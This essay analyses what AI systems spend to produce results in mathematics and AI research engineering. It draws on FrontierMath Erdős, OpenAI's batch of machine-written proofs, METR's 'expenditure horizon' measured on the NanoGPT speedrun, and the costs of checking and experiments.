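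An older set of problems shows the same pattern over a longer period. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, solved six of 48 very hard maths problems in each of two runs, and eight across both. All runs of all models up to then had solved only nine. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of the set. A year of better models added far more than the two problems gained by running GPT-5 Pro a second time.

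### A new model five weeks later

Epoch AI published Bloom's problems on 1 September 2026. By 29 October, the number solved had risen from five to 17, according to the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October.

That release contained 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the papers to an internal model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the company began training that model on 28 August. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes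 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that three hours of this computing would cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Like Astra's $218, that is the cost of a success. If failures cost about the same, the total cost, including failures, was $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 problems on which the model made progress, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the 63 percent it fully solved. Failures may well have cost more than successes, as they did for Astra, in which case these figures are too low.

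Even the top of the range is well below Astra's $44,000, but Bloom had chosen his problems for their difficulty, and Astra had to write every proof in Lean. His 68 problems allow a fairer comparison. At $90,000 per solution, the rate for Astra's last two, 12 more would have cost over $1 million, if Astra could have found them at all. The new model solved many of them, apparently in a few hours each. OpenAI had to pay for another training run first, but it could spread that cost over thousands of problems and the model's other uses.

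OpenAI's earlier results leave the same question about failures open. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the tokens for finding ten new results at roughly $2,000 in total at Sol's prices, or about $400 a result at Astra's. (Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, took the $2,000 to be the price of each one.) OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. But OpenAI didn't disclose how many or what those attempts cost, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out. If Astra had solved one problem in 20 at $400 an attempt, each solution would have cost $8,000, including failures.

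The cost of the most important results is harder to estimate. The October release includes a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had barely been able to exclude any zeros from that region. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it used far more than three hours of computing. They also mention that OpenAI had used swarms of 10,000 agents in earlier work. A few results may therefore have cost far more than the average over hundreds, and those may be the closest to what the last tasks will require.

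Tasks well within a model's abilities cost almost nothing by comparison. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert a day or less. Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. If an expert charges $150 an hour, a day's work costs $1,200, so for a day-long calculation the ratio of Astra's cost to the expert's is about 0.0025. Each of Bloom's problems that Astra solved cost nearly 15,000 times as much as one of these calculations. Much of that difference comes from how close each set of problems is to the limit of Astra's abilities, so a modest improvement in the model could help as much as a very large increase in compute.

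### The expenditure horizon

A proof is either complete or not, but in research engineering, which aims to make software or training methods more efficient, even a small gain counts, so a buyer can see what each extra dollar achieves. In July 2026, METR devised a measure for such work called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

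METR used the NanoGPT speedrun as a test case. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate what people cost, METR interviewed two of the most successful contributors. They had spent about 140 hours on six improvements, which together cut the time by 9.8 percent. That is about 14 hours for each percent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every improvement from its code and discussion, then scaled the estimates up to match what the two contributors had reported. This gave about 16 hours for each percent, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. So if an agent speeds up training by g percent after spending E dollars, its expenditure horizon is the value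 of E at which:

E = $2,500 × g

METR then had six models try to improve on a recent record of about 86 seconds, each with up to $10,000 and 32 chips for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the code, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1 percent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5 percent faster. People would have achieved a 1.5 percent speedup for less than $4,000.

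The horizon is sensitive to the human cost, which METR considers very uncertain:

| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 is more than any agent spent, so using it means assuming that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more after its first $10,000. The human cost is probably too low, since it leaves out the research behind some of the ideas and the time people spent just thinking about the contest, which for one contributor was about 500 hours over a year. The agents' gains would still be small if the human cost were four times as high.

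An agent that beats a person when each has a $1,000 budget may not beat a person with $10,000, even if it is run ten times. METR compares research to picking apples. People can reach all the apples, slowly, while an agent quickly picks the low ones and can't reach the rest. A second run of the same agent mostly finds the same apples. In METR's tests, agents concentrated on adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, largely different combinations of the same few settings. On this account, extra spending soon stops helping, and only a model that can find harder improvements will do much better.

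The data fit this only partly. The newer models were still improving after thousands of dollars of spending, with each doubling of the budget adding a roughly similar gain, as on the familiar logarithmic curve. METR's tests stop too early to show where that curve flattens. But the difference between models was larger than any effect of the budget, and the older models still achieved nothing after a tenfold increase in spending.

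Those models are also out of date. METR reported in November 2026 that newer ones usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. If an agent improves faster than people at every budget, its curve never crosses theirs, so it has no expenditure horizon.

Inventing a new method is harder than tuning an old one. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but neither fully solved the task. Their gains can't be credited entirely to better research skills, because they had already been exposed to the human method.

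### Checking and experiments

In both fields, much of the cost of a result is not included in the cost of running the model. Lean moves the work of checking a proof from people to the model, which then has to write much more. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because it had to derive from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite. At ten tokens a line, that is 12 million tokens, several hundred times as many as in 18 pages of text. Astra may therefore have found correct arguments for some of Bloom's problems but run out of money before it could formalise them.

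Without a Lean proof, experts have to read the argument. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which 30 referees reviewed 39 AI-written proofs, with two or three referees per proof. If each referee needs ten hours and charges $150 an hour, reviewing one proof would cost $3,000 to $4,500, which is more than the estimated compute cost of any ordinary success in OpenAI's October release. Only 42 percent of those results came with a complete Lean proof, so mathematicians would have to read well over 200 proofs. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

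Paying experts to read each proof once is affordable, but paying them to read every failed attempt would not be. If a model succeeds on 9 percent of problems and experts have to check all its answers, each success requires about 11 reviews, which would cost $33,000 to $50,000 at these rates. A model that flags its failed attempts would avoid most of that expense, and for the last tasks to be automated, this could save more money than cheaper tokens.

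Research engineering needs experiments as well as checks. In METR's speedrun tests, chip time for experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. If chip time was 80 percent of a $10,000 run, making the model free would have saved only $2,000. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, or about $280 a record. One of them said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste by giving agents constant access to so many chips. But it found that lowering the agents' costs would hardly have changed their horizons, because the agents were running out of useful ideas.

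Checking the results took more chip time, because timings vary from run to run and METR repeated every promising solution at least 40 times. The person who maintains the speedrun then judged which changes were worth keeping and found some too brittle, such as one that froze part of the model just before it reached the target. By that judgement, about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up was usable, and about half of GPT-5.5's. If Opus 4.8 used its whole $10,000, each usable percent of speed-up cost about $11,000, more than four times what METR estimates people charge.

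On larger models, experiments can be so expensive that the cost of running the agent hardly matters. METR notes that testing a new training method on a leading model may take millions of dollars of training compute. A person would need those experiments too, so the relative cost of AI and human work depends mainly on who chooses experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed and interpreted the experiments, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

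If a person needs $1 million of experiments, a model that is 2.3 times as efficient needs about $435,000. Saving over half a million dollars would justify a lot of inference. Better judgement can therefore lower the total compute needed for a hard task, even when the model thinks for longer about each step. Forecasts based on the effective FLOP gap don't count experimental compute, and including it could raise or lower their estimates.

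### Work that needs doing only once

The $44,000 spent on a proof would pay for about seven weeks of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. Erdős posed problem 1 in 1931, and mathematicians had not settled it in the 95 years since. There is no human price for such a result, because nobody could have promised to deliver it. The buyer therefore has to compare the cost with what the result is worth.

Because everyone can reuse a proof, what matters is its cost per use:

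cost per use = (spending on all attempts + checking) / number of uses + cost of applying the result

If a proof costs $44,000 to find and $4,000 to check, and a thousand later papers rely on it, it costs $48 per paper. If diagnosing a rare illness took as much compute as finding the proof, a hospital would pay $44,000 for each patient, compared with perhaps $1,200 for a day of a specialist's time, so it would keep the specialist. A high cost per success can therefore delay automation for years in work that must be repeated for each case, while barely affecting it in work whose results are widely reused.

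Some papers in the October release already use results from others in it. Leech and colleagues report that four of the other papers cite the proof about the zeta function. Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, and that proof depends on two more of the new results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects much wider use once mathematicians understand the ideas. Understanding them well enough to apply them takes time and effort, though AI may take over some of that work too.

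Computer security has similar one-off tasks. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to find weaknesses in cryptography with its Claude Mythos Preview model. That would be far too expensive for a routine check of one company's software, but it could be cheap for finding a flaw in a method that many companies use, because one discovery lets all of them fix it.

Improvements to AI training fall in between. On a training run that costs $1 billion, a 1 percent gain in efficiency is worth $10 million, so a developer would hardly care whether finding it cost $2,500 or $11,000. But the gain has to carry over to the new model. The speedrun's maintainer thought the agents' adjustments were less useful for other models than the more general changes people often make. If agents have to tune each new model from scratch, the developer pays for that research every time instead of once.

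AI companies seem willing to pay such recurring costs. Inference for each of the heaviest users on OpenAI's research staff costs more than $7,000 a day, or over $1.75 million in 250 working days. That is several times the $300,000 salary that METR treats as reasonable for a junior AI researcher. Few employers could justify spending that much on work whose results benefit only one customer.

Each theorem needs only one proof, but research never runs out of new problems, so the total cost of automating mathematics still depends on the price of each success. At $44,000 each, 100,000 results a year would cost $4.4 billion, a small fraction of the trillions of dollars the world spends on research and development each year. At $12 million each, they would cost $1.2 trillion, and only the most valuable problems would be worth attempting until a better model arrived.
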